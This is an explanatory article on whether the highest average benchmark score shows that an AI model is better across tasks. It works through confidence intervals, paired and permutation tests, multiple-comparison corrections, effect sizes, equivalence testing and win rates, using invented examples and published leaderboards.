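# Does the Highest Average Benchmark Score Show That a Model Is Better Across Tasks?

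## What first place on an average says, and what "state of the art" adds

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) models, with a fixed set of problems and a fixed way of marking the answers, so that anyone can compare different models' scores. Companies quote benchmark results when they release a model, and researchers quote them when they propose a new method. The model with the highest score tends to be called "state of the art" (SOTA). On many benchmarks that score is an average over quite different tests, but readers often take the label to mean more than a high average.

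### Tasks, suites and leaderboards

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and testing portions, a metric that scores the answers, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images a model gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

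MNIST is a single test, while a suite combines a model's scores on several tests into one number. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam for language models, covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. A more recent suite is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in the index, grouped under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

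Benchmarks use different names for the units they average over. Oh (2026), in *Position*, points out that language benchmarks have subjects, speech recognition has corpora (collections of recordings), video generation has dimensions of quality and forecasting has datasets. The arithmetic is the same in every case, so we can call them all tasks and write *k* for the number of tasks in a suite. What counts as one task is partly a choice. When Oh analysed a forecasting benchmark, each prediction horizon (how far ahead the model has to forecast) counted as a separate task, so 18 datasets became 72 tasks.

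A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their combined score. In *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, Souissi (2026) reports that in the first week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second with 59. Souissi cautions in the headline that a single ranking is no longer enough.

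### What the mean keeps and what it drops

The commonest way to combine the scores is the mean score, the plain arithmetic average. Write *s* with the subscripts *m* and *i* for the score of model *m* on task *i*. The mean score of the model is then

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{m,i}$$

Each score in that sum is usually an average over the task's questions, so the mean score is an average of averages. Every task has the same weight, 1/*k*, whether it has a hundred questions or ten thousand.

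A closer comparison goes task by task. Suppose that model A has the higher mean and B is a rival. The per-task difference on task *i* is

$$\delta_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$$

which is positive where A did better and negative where B did. (Some benchmarks record errors, so that a low score is good. There the subtraction runs the other way round, and a positive value still favours the leader.)

Adding up the differences and dividing by *k* gives back the gap between the two means:

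$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i = \bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$$

The lead on a leaderboard is the average per-task difference, so it determines only the sum of the *k* differences. With ten tasks and a lead of one point, the differences add up to ten points, but the leading model could have won every task by one point, or won one task by a wide margin and narrowly lost the others.

An invented case with three models and ten tasks has both patterns in it. Higher scores are better.

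| Task | A | B | C | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 60 | 73.5 | +15 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 71 | 70 | 69.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 66 | 65 | 65.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 80 | 80.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 59 | 60 | 58 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | 64 | 65 | 63 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | 77 | 78 | 76 | −1 | +1 |
| 8 | 68 | 70 | 67 | −2 | +1 |
| 9 | 72 | 73 | 71 | −1 | +1 |
| 10 | 67 | 69 | 66 | −2 | +1 |
| **Mean** | **70** | **69** | **69** | **+1** | **+1** |

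A's average is exactly one point higher than both B's and C's. A beats C on every task, by at most a point and a half. It beats B on only four tasks, one of them by fifteen points, and loses the other six by a point or two. A leaderboard that shows only the averages has B and C tied, so a reader can't tell that A's lead over B depends on one task while its lead over C is spread across all ten.

### How often researchers use the phrase

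A 1910 engineering manual used "state of the art" for the level that gas turbine design had reached. In European patent law, the term covers everything that was public before an application's filing date, good or bad. Machine learning researchers use it more narrowly, for the best result so far. When they call a model state of the art, they are claiming that it outperforms the known alternatives, and the usual evidence is first place on a mean score.

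Even in this narrow sense, a method is state of the art (SOTA) only with respect to a particular dataset, training-test split, metric, preprocessing method, computing budget and date. Qiu (2026) writes in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* that "SOTA is a relation, not a property". If one of these conditions changes, another method may come first.

Oh counted how many accepted papers use the phrase in their abstracts at six large conferences: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS (general machine learning), AAAI (AI as a whole), CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (computational linguistics). The table gives the percentage of abstracts with the phrase and the underlying numbers for the latest year.

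| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 22.3 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 21.7 | 23.4 | 783 of 3,342 |
| ICLR | 28.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.4 | 903 of 3,704 |
| NeurIPS | 25.0 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 1,611 of 5,812 |
| AAAI | 36.8 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 1,158 of 3,182 |
| CVPR | 53.3 | 51.8 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 1,184 of 2,871 |
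| ACL | 32.7 | 30.1 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 335 of 1,699 |

Across the six conferences, the phrase "state of the art" appeared in the abstracts of 2,863 of 8,576 papers (33%) in 2021 and 5,974 of 20,610 (29%) in 2025. The number of such abstracts doubled because the conferences grew. The share fell, most steeply at CVPR and ACL, so these figures don't suggest that the phrase is spreading.

*Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) describes the archive that supplied the records. Its software collects submissions and reviews from OpenReview, which several conferences use for peer review. Where a conference offers no such access, the software collects lists of accepted papers from official websites. Oh kept only accepted papers, used the main and special tracks of AAAI, and excluded Findings, the secondary set of papers at ACL. Oh then flagged every abstract containing "state-of-the-art", "state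 of the art", "SOTA" or a close variant, regardless of capitalization. Oh warns that the totals may differ slightly from the official ones.

A keyword search of this kind can miss claims of a top result and flag abstracts that make no such claim. It misses an abstract that says "our model achieves the best performance", as Oh acknowledges, so Oh suspects that the true rate is higher. It also flags abstracts that say state-of-the-art models fail a new test, or that a method uses fewer resources than the state of the art and is nearly as good. It would flag the abstract of *Position*, which begins "State-of-the-Art (SOTA) claims" and goes on to criticise such claims. The count also includes papers that evaluate a method on a single dataset, where there is no average over tasks to argue about. Oh kept these deliberately because the aim was to measure how common the language is.

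Oh nonetheless goes from describing papers as "mentioning" the phrase to saying that they "explicitly claim" top performance, and the data support only the first description. In 2025, between a fifth and two fifths of abstracts contained the phrase, depending on the conference. Someone would have to read the abstracts to find out how many of them base a claim of superiority on a mean score.

### From first place to "better across tasks"

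Readers see that model A has the highest mean score on a benchmark suite and conclude that A is better than its rivals across tasks.

The three invented models show that a higher mean score is not enough to conclude that a model is better across tasks. A leads B and C by the same margin in mean score. A is better than C across tasks, at least for these ten, but it is doubtful at best that A is better than B, because B beats A on more tasks than it loses.

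Freiesleben and Zezulka have a formula for this. They borrow it from the theory of psychological testing, where a similar gap separates a score on an intelligence test from a statement about someone's intelligence:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

*M(F)* stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *I* for the conclusion somebody wants to draw, and *A* (which has nothing to do with model A) for the additional assumptions. The scores and the assumptions together support the conclusion. For the step from a top average to "better across tasks", the assumptions that usually go unstated are these:

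1. The lead is not chance. With a fresh set of questions of the same kind, or another run of the same models, A would still come first.
2. The lead is large enough to matter.
3. A wins on most of the tasks.
4. The lead survives the removal of a few tasks.
5. The lead extends to tasks outside the suite.
6. The lead does not depend on the aggregation rule, the method that turns scores on many tasks into one ranking. The mean is one such rule. The median and the average rank are others.

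Much of this list overlaps with Oh's. Oh writes that readers of a state-of-the-art claim may expect a better average, a meaningfully large improvement, consistent wins across tasks and a ranking that is stable under small changes, but that current practice verifies only the better average. Oh then tested the other expectations on ten public leaderboards. The assumption about tasks outside the suite corresponds to what Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation, the step from one benchmark to other relevant ones. They discuss chance as part of generalisation, for which they give three conditions that are together sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, they are a random sample from a single source, and there are enough of them. They say only of the aggregation rule that suites raise additional questions about how to combine scores.

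Oh's list is an interpretation of "state of the art" that isn't based on a survey of readers, who may not read that much into the phrase. In the abstract on the ICML website, Oh writes that claiming SOTA "implies robust superiority", but in the published paper, only that the claim "carries implicit assumptions". A researcher who uses the phrase to mean only "highest average on this suite" has said something true.

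Some evidence from outside computer science suggests that people take the label further than that. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) discuss how sociologists choose tools for analysing text. They define the "state-of-the-art fallacy" as the belief that the tool computer scientists rank as best will work across topics, domains and questions. They applied newer methods to 238,892 college admissions essays that earlier research had analysed with older ones, and found no meaningful improvement. This is a good counterexample to the belief, but it doesn't show how many sociologists hold it.

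*More than Marketing?* (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with AI in universities, companies and policy. Those in product and policy work often found existing benchmarks insufficient for real decisions, and built internal tests or evaluated models in other ways. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this caution is, but they suggest that people with a product at stake have learned to give leaderboards less weight.

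The assumptions can also fail separately. A lead may be well beyond chance but too small for users to notice. A model may win on most tasks in a suite but lose on tasks the suite leaves out, or fail on the one task a particular reader cares about. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which spans eleven domains from chip design to law, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The same headline that announced this result called the model bad at software engineering. A model with one weak domain could still win the other ten, but that would be a poor reason for a software company to buy it.

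It is also not enough to support each assumption separately. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that "warranted links don't automatically make a warranted chain". Reynolds' example is legal research, where a benchmark result and a study of the tool in use can each be sound without connecting to each other. The same can happen with a leaderboard. One analysis might show that A's lead on this year's suite is not due to chance, and another that A won on most tasks in last year's version, with different prompts. Both findings could be correct without showing that the current lead is spread over most of the current tasks.

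Qiu ranks the possible claims by how much evidence they need. The first, which needs the least, is the numerical claim that a model's outputs obtained a certain score. The second is the comparative claim that the model outperforms specified rivals under matched conditions. The third is that the gain is due to the idea its authors propose, the fourth is that the gain survives independent tests and relevant changes of conditions, and the fifth is that the model improves the real task behind the benchmark. Qiu judges that a leaderboard normally establishes the first two at most. "A has the highest mean on this suite" is within those two, but "A is better across tasks" needs more evidence if "tasks" includes any outside the suite.

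Some of the assumptions are easier to check than others. Anyone with the published per-task scores can work out how large the lead is compared with the differences between tasks, how many tasks the leader wins, what happens when some tasks are dropped, and who comes first under another aggregation rule. It is harder to judge whether the lead could be due to chance, because a score of 75 on a task could come from forty questions or four thousand. The scores also give only indirect evidence about tasks outside the suite.

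## Whether the lead is more than chance, and large enough to matter

A model that answers 75% of a task's questions correctly might have scored higher or lower on other questions of the same kind. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. With forty questions, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 88%. With four thousand, it runs from about 74% to 76%, so a one-point lead on that task could still easily be chance.

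A lead may be due to chance, vary widely from task to task, or be too small to matter in use. Writers often merge these questions, even though a gap on a short test can be big enough to matter and still be indistinguishable from noise. For instance, Oh introduces a test of size by asking, "Is the performance gap meaningful, or is it indistinguishable from noise?"

### Where the noise comes from

The standard error (SE) measures how far a score typically strays from its true value because of the particular questions in the test. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, then

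$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. At 75% correct, the standard error is 6.8 points with forty questions and 0.68 points with four thousand. A hundred times as many questions make the score only ten times as precise.

The mean score of a suite has a standard error too, which combines those of its *k* tasks:

$$SE(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} SE_i^2}$$

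Averaging reduces the noise, but every task has the same weight, so the tasks with the fewest questions contribute most of the noise that remains. If a suite has one task with 40 questions and one with 4,000, and a model scores 75% on both, the standard error of its mean score is 3.4 points, nearly all of it from the 40-question task.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, had this problem with a benchmark of 39 language models for the German public sector. One of their summarization datasets had 40 documents and the public ones had more than 800, but all the datasets counted equally. When they weighted the datasets by size instead, the confidence intervals shrank by 56% to 68%. In question answering, the group made up of the leader and the models they could not separate from it shrank from 16 to 4. They still kept the equal weights, because the small datasets were closer to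 the work of German administrators.

The number of questions also affects whether chance could explain the lead of invented model A over invented model B, which is one point over ten tasks. If each task has forty questions, the standard error of the lead is about 3.2 points, and chance could easily explain it. If each has four thousand, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and A would almost certainly lead again with fresh questions for the same ten tasks, even though its whole lead comes from task 1.

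Scores also vary from run to run. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation separately from the effect of the choice of tasks. Seven models each attempted 100 programming tasks five times. Engineers had written the tasks as change requests for real software projects, and a grader gave partial credit. The margin of error on a model's mean score was between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points for run-to-run variation, and between ±3.3 and ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks. A different set of 100 tasks of the same kind would therefore change the scores much more than another run would.

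Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent of the seven on individual tasks, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points between attempts at the same task. But its mean score varied the least (±0.4), because the high and low scores cancelled out over 100 tasks.

Five attempts at one task give less information about a model than one attempt at each of five different tasks, because the repeated attempts share the same task's difficulty. An analyst who treats them as independent gets a standard error that is too small. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) cites work by Evan Miller in which the correct standard error could be more than three times the naive one.

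Prompts and settings also change scores, and adding questions doesn't average out their effect. Dalerci and colleagues had 15 models summarize 850 EU legal documents with three different prompts. Some models moved up to seven places in the ranking by overall score. A typical model's score varied by only 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. But the models in the middle were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one of them several places.

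Other settings can have much larger effects. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on computer work in which other agents gave them false or outdated information. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of the tasks at low reasoning effort but only 3.0% at high effort, where long reasoning left less room for actions. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% when it could take 20 steps and 29.2% when it could take 40. The usual confidence interval accounts only for the choice of questions, so two models with widely separated intervals could still swap places if both had more steps.

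Marking errors can also affect which model leads. Many benchmarks use an AI model to judge the answers. When Dalerci and colleagues compared three such judges, the scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated readings by the same judge. Answer keys contain mistakes too. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), lexicographers checked a test in which a model picks the sense of a word in a sentence. They changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions. The best model scored 95.6% on the corrected test, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable. When models make so few mistakes, a handful of errors in the key can decide which comes first.

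### Why a paired comparison is sharper

A common way to compare two models is to draw a confidence interval around each score and see whether the intervals overlap. This wastes information when both models have done the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes the difficulty they share. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks, the standard error of the lead is

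$$SE(\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B)=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

The higher the correlation, the smaller the standard error. A comparison that treats the models as unrelated sets *r* to zero.

In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% (±4.7) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7% (±5.5), a lead of 3.6 points. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.42. The formula gives the lead a margin of error of ±7.2 points if we ignore this correlation and ±5.5 if we include it. The smaller margin agrees with the 95% interval that Vrdoljak and colleagues obtained by resampling, which ran from −1.4 to +9.7 points. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the lead.

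They also ran a permutation test. If the two models were equally good, each per-task difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. So they flipped the signs at random 20,000 times and counted how often the average difference was at least as far from zero as the real one. This happened about one time in five (p = 0.20), so the difference is not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold. Opus scored higher on 53 tasks, tied on 6 and scored lower on 41, and the two models were at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks.

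Whether Opus's 3.6-point lead could be chance depends on whether we imagine repeating the test with the same tasks or new ones. The two models' run-to-run margins (±1.9 and ±1.5) combine to about ±2.4 points, or ±2.9 if we allow for there being only five runs. The lead is larger than either combined margin. If someone reran both models on the same 100 tasks, Opus would probably lead again, but it might not on 100 new tasks of the same kind.

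Vrdoljak and colleagues call the two models "statistically tied", but a p-value of 0.20 doesn't show that they are equal. The interval reaches +9.7, so it is compatible with either a large lead for Opus or none. The benchmark has too few tasks to distinguish between the two possibilities. On these figures, it would need about 480 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3.6 points.

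An accounting benchmark shows the opposite case, in which the intervals overlap but the lead is significant. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten fictional companies, and scored each answer by the percentage of an expert's criteria it met. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4% (interval 52.7 to 60.2), and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came second with 52.6% (49.0 to 56.3). The intervals overlap by more than three points, and treating the two scores as independent would give the 3.8-point lead a margin of ±5.2 points. In the paired test, the lead was significant even after a correction for the number of comparisons.

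The overlap rule is strict even when models' scores are uncorrelated. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores reaches 3.9 standard errors. In an ordinary test of uncorrelated scores, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant, and in a paired test of scores with a correlation of 0.42, 2.1 is enough. Dalerci and colleagues used overlap to decide which models they could not separate from the leader, and found 16 for question answering and 10 overall. Paired tests would probably have given smaller groups.

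### Correcting for many comparisons

Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and an analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method applies that stricter threshold to the smallest p-value, then relaxes it for each larger p-value in turn, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

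Benchek and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 34 of their 36 gaps remained significant. But most of those gaps are between models several places apart in the ranking. Of the eight gaps between neighbours, six remained significant, three of them narrowly. Fable's lead over Muse Spark was one of those three. The published significance levels imply that its uncorrected p-value was at least 0.008, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0014 for 36 comparisons. Under this stricter correction, the top two models in accounting would also count as indistinguishable.

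Lai and colleagues did use Bonferroni, on 600 tasks scored pass or fail. They applied McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. If the models are equally good, those tasks should split about evenly. Among ten models with the same limit of 20 steps, 21 of 45 pairs differed significantly. Claude Opus 5 led the ten with 25.2%, but its leads over six of the other nine, which scored as low as 19.8%, were not significant. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.5 points more than Opus 5, but that lead wasn't significant either, and Astra had a larger step limit.

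These results make the models look closer than the evidence requires. Opus 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by 5.2 points with a p-value of 0.0015, just above the Bonferroni threshold for 45 comparisons (0.0011). The difference would have been significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. So the choice of correction explains part of the contrast between accounting, where 34 of 36 gaps remained significant, and these results, where seven of ten models are in the leading group.

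Models in a leading group can still differ significantly from each other. GPT-5.6 Sol (24.5%) was significantly better than GPT-5.6 Terra (20.0%), although the test could not separate either from Opus 5. Opus 5 led Terra by more than Sol did, but the evidence for its lead was weaker. This is probably because Sol and Terra come from the same company and tend to pass the same tasks, which makes the paired comparison between them more precise.

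Chandrahas applied Holm's method to an older ranking. The evalci library automates tests of this kind, and as a demonstration Chandrahas took the MMLU accuracies of nine models from the 2024 paper on Llama 3. The test has 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant:

| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap (points) |
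|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |

Nobody had published which questions each model got right, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as unrelated. A paired test could only have found more of the gaps significant, so three is an upper limit on the number that were not. Those three narrowly missed significance, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Without correction, the usual formula gives each a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03. On a test this long, chance is a serious explanation for leads of about a point or less, but it quickly becomes a poor one for larger leads.

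Even after corrections, the leader's margin is biased upward, because good luck helps a model get the highest observed score. When several models are about equally good, the leader has probably had more luck than the rest, so its lead is likely to shrink if the test is repeated.

### The lead compared with the spread across tasks

The effect size *d* compares a lead with how much it varies from task to task. It is the mean per-task difference divided by the standard deviation of the per-task differences:

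$$d=\frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta}, \qquad s_\delta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\delta_i-\bar{\delta})^2}$$

Model A's differences from B are +15, three times +1, four times −1 and twice −2. Their mean is 1, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 230. Dividing that sum by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 5.06, so *d* is 1/5.06, or about 0.20. A also leads C by one point on average, but those differences are all between +0.5 and +1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so *d* is 3.0, about fifteen times as large.

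Oh counts a lead as too small if *d* is 0.2 or less. A's lead over B is so close to this threshold that the result depends on whether the formula for *d* uses *k* − 1 or *k*. With *k* − 1, *d* is 0.198, so the lead is too small. Some software divides by *k* instead, which gives 0.209, just above the threshold.

The effect size has a simple relation to the paired *t* statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard error. Since that standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of *k*,

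$$t=\frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta/\sqrt{k}}=d\sqrt{k}$$

This test treats the tasks as a sample, so its results apply to other tasks of the same kind. A lead is significant at the 5% level if *t* is at least about 2, or somewhat more when there are few tasks. *t* is 0.6 for A's lead over B and 9.5 for its lead over C.

The same effect size can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on the number of tasks. For suites of different sizes, the table shows how strong the evidence from a *d* of 0.2 is, the *d* needed for a significant lead, and the *d* of a leader that wins one task and ties the rest.

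| Tasks (*k*) | *t* if *d* = 0.2 | *d* needed for significance | *d* if the lead rests on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 13 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 57 | 1.51 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Oh's figures for public leaderboards fit this pattern. On a speech recognition leaderboard with eight tasks, 70% of leads between pairs of top models had an effect size (*d*) above 0.2, but only 9% were significant in a paired rank-based test. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, 77% passed the same threshold and 75% were significant. With only eight tasks, passing the threshold is little evidence that a lead is more than chance.

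The last column follows from the definition. Suppose the leader wins one task by *c* points and ties the other *k* − 1. The mean difference is *c*/*k*. The squared distances from the mean add up to

$$\left(c-\frac{c}{k}\right)^2+(k-1)\left(\frac{c}{k}\right)^2=\frac{c^2(k-1)}{k}$$

Dividing by *k* − 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of *c*/√*k*, and so

$$d=\frac{c/k}{c/\sqrt{k}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

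If a model wins one task and ties on the rest, its effect size *d* is the same whether it wins by one point or fifty. That effect size is above 0.2 whenever the suite has fewer than 25 tasks, as do five of the ten leaderboards that Oh analysed. The *t* statistic is more useful as a warning here, because it is always 1 for such a lead, however many tasks there are.

This seems to happen on one of those five leaderboards, which uses 13 tasks to rank methods for predicting numbers from tables of data. A lead that rests on one of 13 tasks has a *d* of 0.28, which was also the average effect size over all 190 pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Only 3% of the leads failed the test of effect size, although nearly half failed Oh's test of how many tasks the leader wins. The errors on this leaderboard are in each dataset's own units, so a dataset with very large numbers could outweigh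 the other twelve and decide almost every comparison. That would explain the figures, though Oh doesn't suggest it.

Splitting one task into several similar ones inflates the *t* statistic. The forecasting benchmark mentioned earlier counts each dataset four times, once per prediction horizon. If a model's advantage were about the same at all four horizons, counting them separately would double *t* without adding any new evidence, while *d* would hardly change.

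Neither statistic measures whether a lead is important. If we divided A's differences from C by a hundred, A would lead by only a hundredth of a point, but *d* would still be 3.0. With the original spread, A would need a lead of only 0.07 points for a *d* of 0.2. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, where the differences between the top two models have a standard deviation of about 28 points, the same *d* would require a lead of 5.6 points. The actual lead is 3.6 points, which gives a *d* of 0.13. A software company might well care about that lead, even though its *d* is lower than that of A's hypothetical 0.07-point lead, which nobody would care about.

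Oh misdescribes the threshold, writing that at a *d* of 0.2 the gap "only slightly exceeds task-to-task variation". At that value, the gap is a fifth of the variation. It would slightly exceed the variation at a *d* just above 1.

The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling a *d* of 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large in a textbook for the behavioural sciences. The familiar version of Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores. The version here divides by the spread of paired differences, which shrinks as two models' scores become more strongly correlated. For two models with equally spread scores and a correlation of 0.9, it is more than twice as large as the familiar version. Cohen's labels therefore don't carry over directly, and even in the behavioural sciences they didn't show how much a difference matters in practice.

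### The smallest difference that matters

A better approach is to decide, before looking at the results, how many points a lead must be to matter in practice. Statisticians call this the smallest difference of interest. If the whole confidence interval for the lead is above it, the leader is ahead by enough to matter. If the interval falls entirely between minus and plus that difference, the two models are equivalent for the purpose at hand. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

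The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the data rule out a lead as large as the chosen difference, and the other whether they rule out a deficit as large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the lead lies between those two bounds. A small or noisy benchmark makes it easy to find "no difference" in an ordinary significance test, but it makes equivalence harder to show because it widens the interval.

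Suppose a lead of less than two points would make no difference to a user of the invented models. The 90% interval for A's lead over C runs from 0.8 to 1.2 points. A is better than C beyond reasonable doubt, and the effect size is very large, but the two are equivalent for this user because the whole interval is below two points. The interval for A's lead over B runs from −1.9 to +3.9 points, so that comparison is undecided.

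It is also unclear whether Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE is more than chance. A normal approximation gives a 90% interval for the lead of about −1 to +8 points. If five points is the smallest difference that matters, we can't conclude that Opus is ahead by that much or that the two models are equivalent.

Equivalence tests are still rare in AI benchmarking, but Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Response drift across frontier large language models*. They asked 47 people to rate how closely ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched an expert's reference answers. Eight chatbots scored between 77.6% and 80.5% on a measure of deviation from the reference, where lower is better. All 28 pairs among these eight were equivalent within a bound of five points, and 24 were still equivalent when the bound was three points. The other four pairs involved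 the chatbots at the two ends of the range.

The same data show how a difference can be real but too small to matter. Aledhari and colleagues call the eight chatbots statistically indistinguishable, but their tests ignored that all eight had answered the same questions. The chatbots' scores had correlations of at least 0.85. These correlations and the published intervals imply a standard error of less than one point for the 2.8-point difference between Llama and ChatGPT. A paired test would probably find that Llama's answers were closer to the reference answers. The two are still equivalent by the five-point standard, at least on this measure. Closeness to the reference doesn't measure correctness, because a good answer can differ from the reference.

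People can also test whether a model is equivalent to human experts, as Philippov and colleagues did with word meanings. For three of the four ways they grouped closely related senses, a top model's agreement with lexicographers was statistically equivalent to the lexicographers' agreement with one another. With the dictionary's finest distinctions, the model was significantly worse.

How large a lead must be to matter depends on how the models will be used and what they cost. In a test of spending limits by Benchek and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 per task when it could spend up to $50, and Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25. Their scores were within four points of each other. Four points may not be worth six times the price to a firm with thousands of routine entries to post, but they might be to a firm whose mistakes are expensive. The score may also be the wrong measure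 to compare, because it includes credit for partly correct work. Fable met every criterion in a single attempt on only 9.5% of tasks, against 7.7% for Muse Spark.

Which model is better for someone can depend on how they use it. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. Someone who can run a model several times and check the results would do better with Opus. But Astra earned full credit on all five attempts on 15 tasks, against 9 for Opus, and typically needed about a fifth as many steps. For someone who needs the first attempt to be right, that consistency could matter more than Opus's 3.6-point lead on the average.

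## Whether the leader wins on most tasks

A model can have the highest mean score and still lose to a rival on most tasks, as invented model A does against invented model B. The win rate makes this visible. It is the share of tasks on which the leader beats a given rival:

$$WR(A,B)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[\delta_i>0]$$

The expression after the sum equals 1 if the per-task difference is positive and 0 otherwise. A beats B on four of the ten tasks, so its win rate is 0.4 against B, and it is 1 against C.

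Counting wins avoids two problems with averages. Scores on different tasks may not be comparable, and one excellent result can offset poor results on all the other tasks. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, thought these problems serious enough to rule out averages. Demšar surveyed papers from the ICML conferences of 1999 to 2003 that compared classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories). No more than 10% of these papers in any year averaged over data sets, which Demšar took as a sign that researchers found such averages meaningless. Many leaderboards now rank models by such averages.

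Analysts count ties in different ways. Oh's formula above counts a tie as a win for neither model, so the two models' win rates can add up to less than 1. Demšar splits ties evenly between the two, and some analysts drop them. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, where Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on 53 of 100 tasks and tied on 6, Opus has a win rate of 53% by Oh's rule and 56% by Demšar's. The choice matters more in a small suite. Demšar compared two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 data sets. The version with one tuned setting won ten, lost two and tied two. Its win rate is 71% by Oh's rule, 79% by Demšar's, and 83% if ties are dropped.

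### Two tests for a count of wins

If two models are equally good, each task is like a coin toss. The sign test gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the wins did. For A's four wins and six losses against B, that probability is 0.75, so the count is no evidence that either model is better. For A's ten wins over C, the probability is 0.002. With ten tasks, a model needs at least nine wins for a significant result at the 5% level.

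In the C4.5 comparison, the treatment of ties decides the result. With ties split, the tuned version has 11 wins out of 14, and the exact probability is 0.057. Without the ties, it has 10 out of 12, and the probability is 0.039. (Demšar calls 11 out of 14 significant, but the table of critical values behind that verdict seems to use an approximation that is slightly too generous.)

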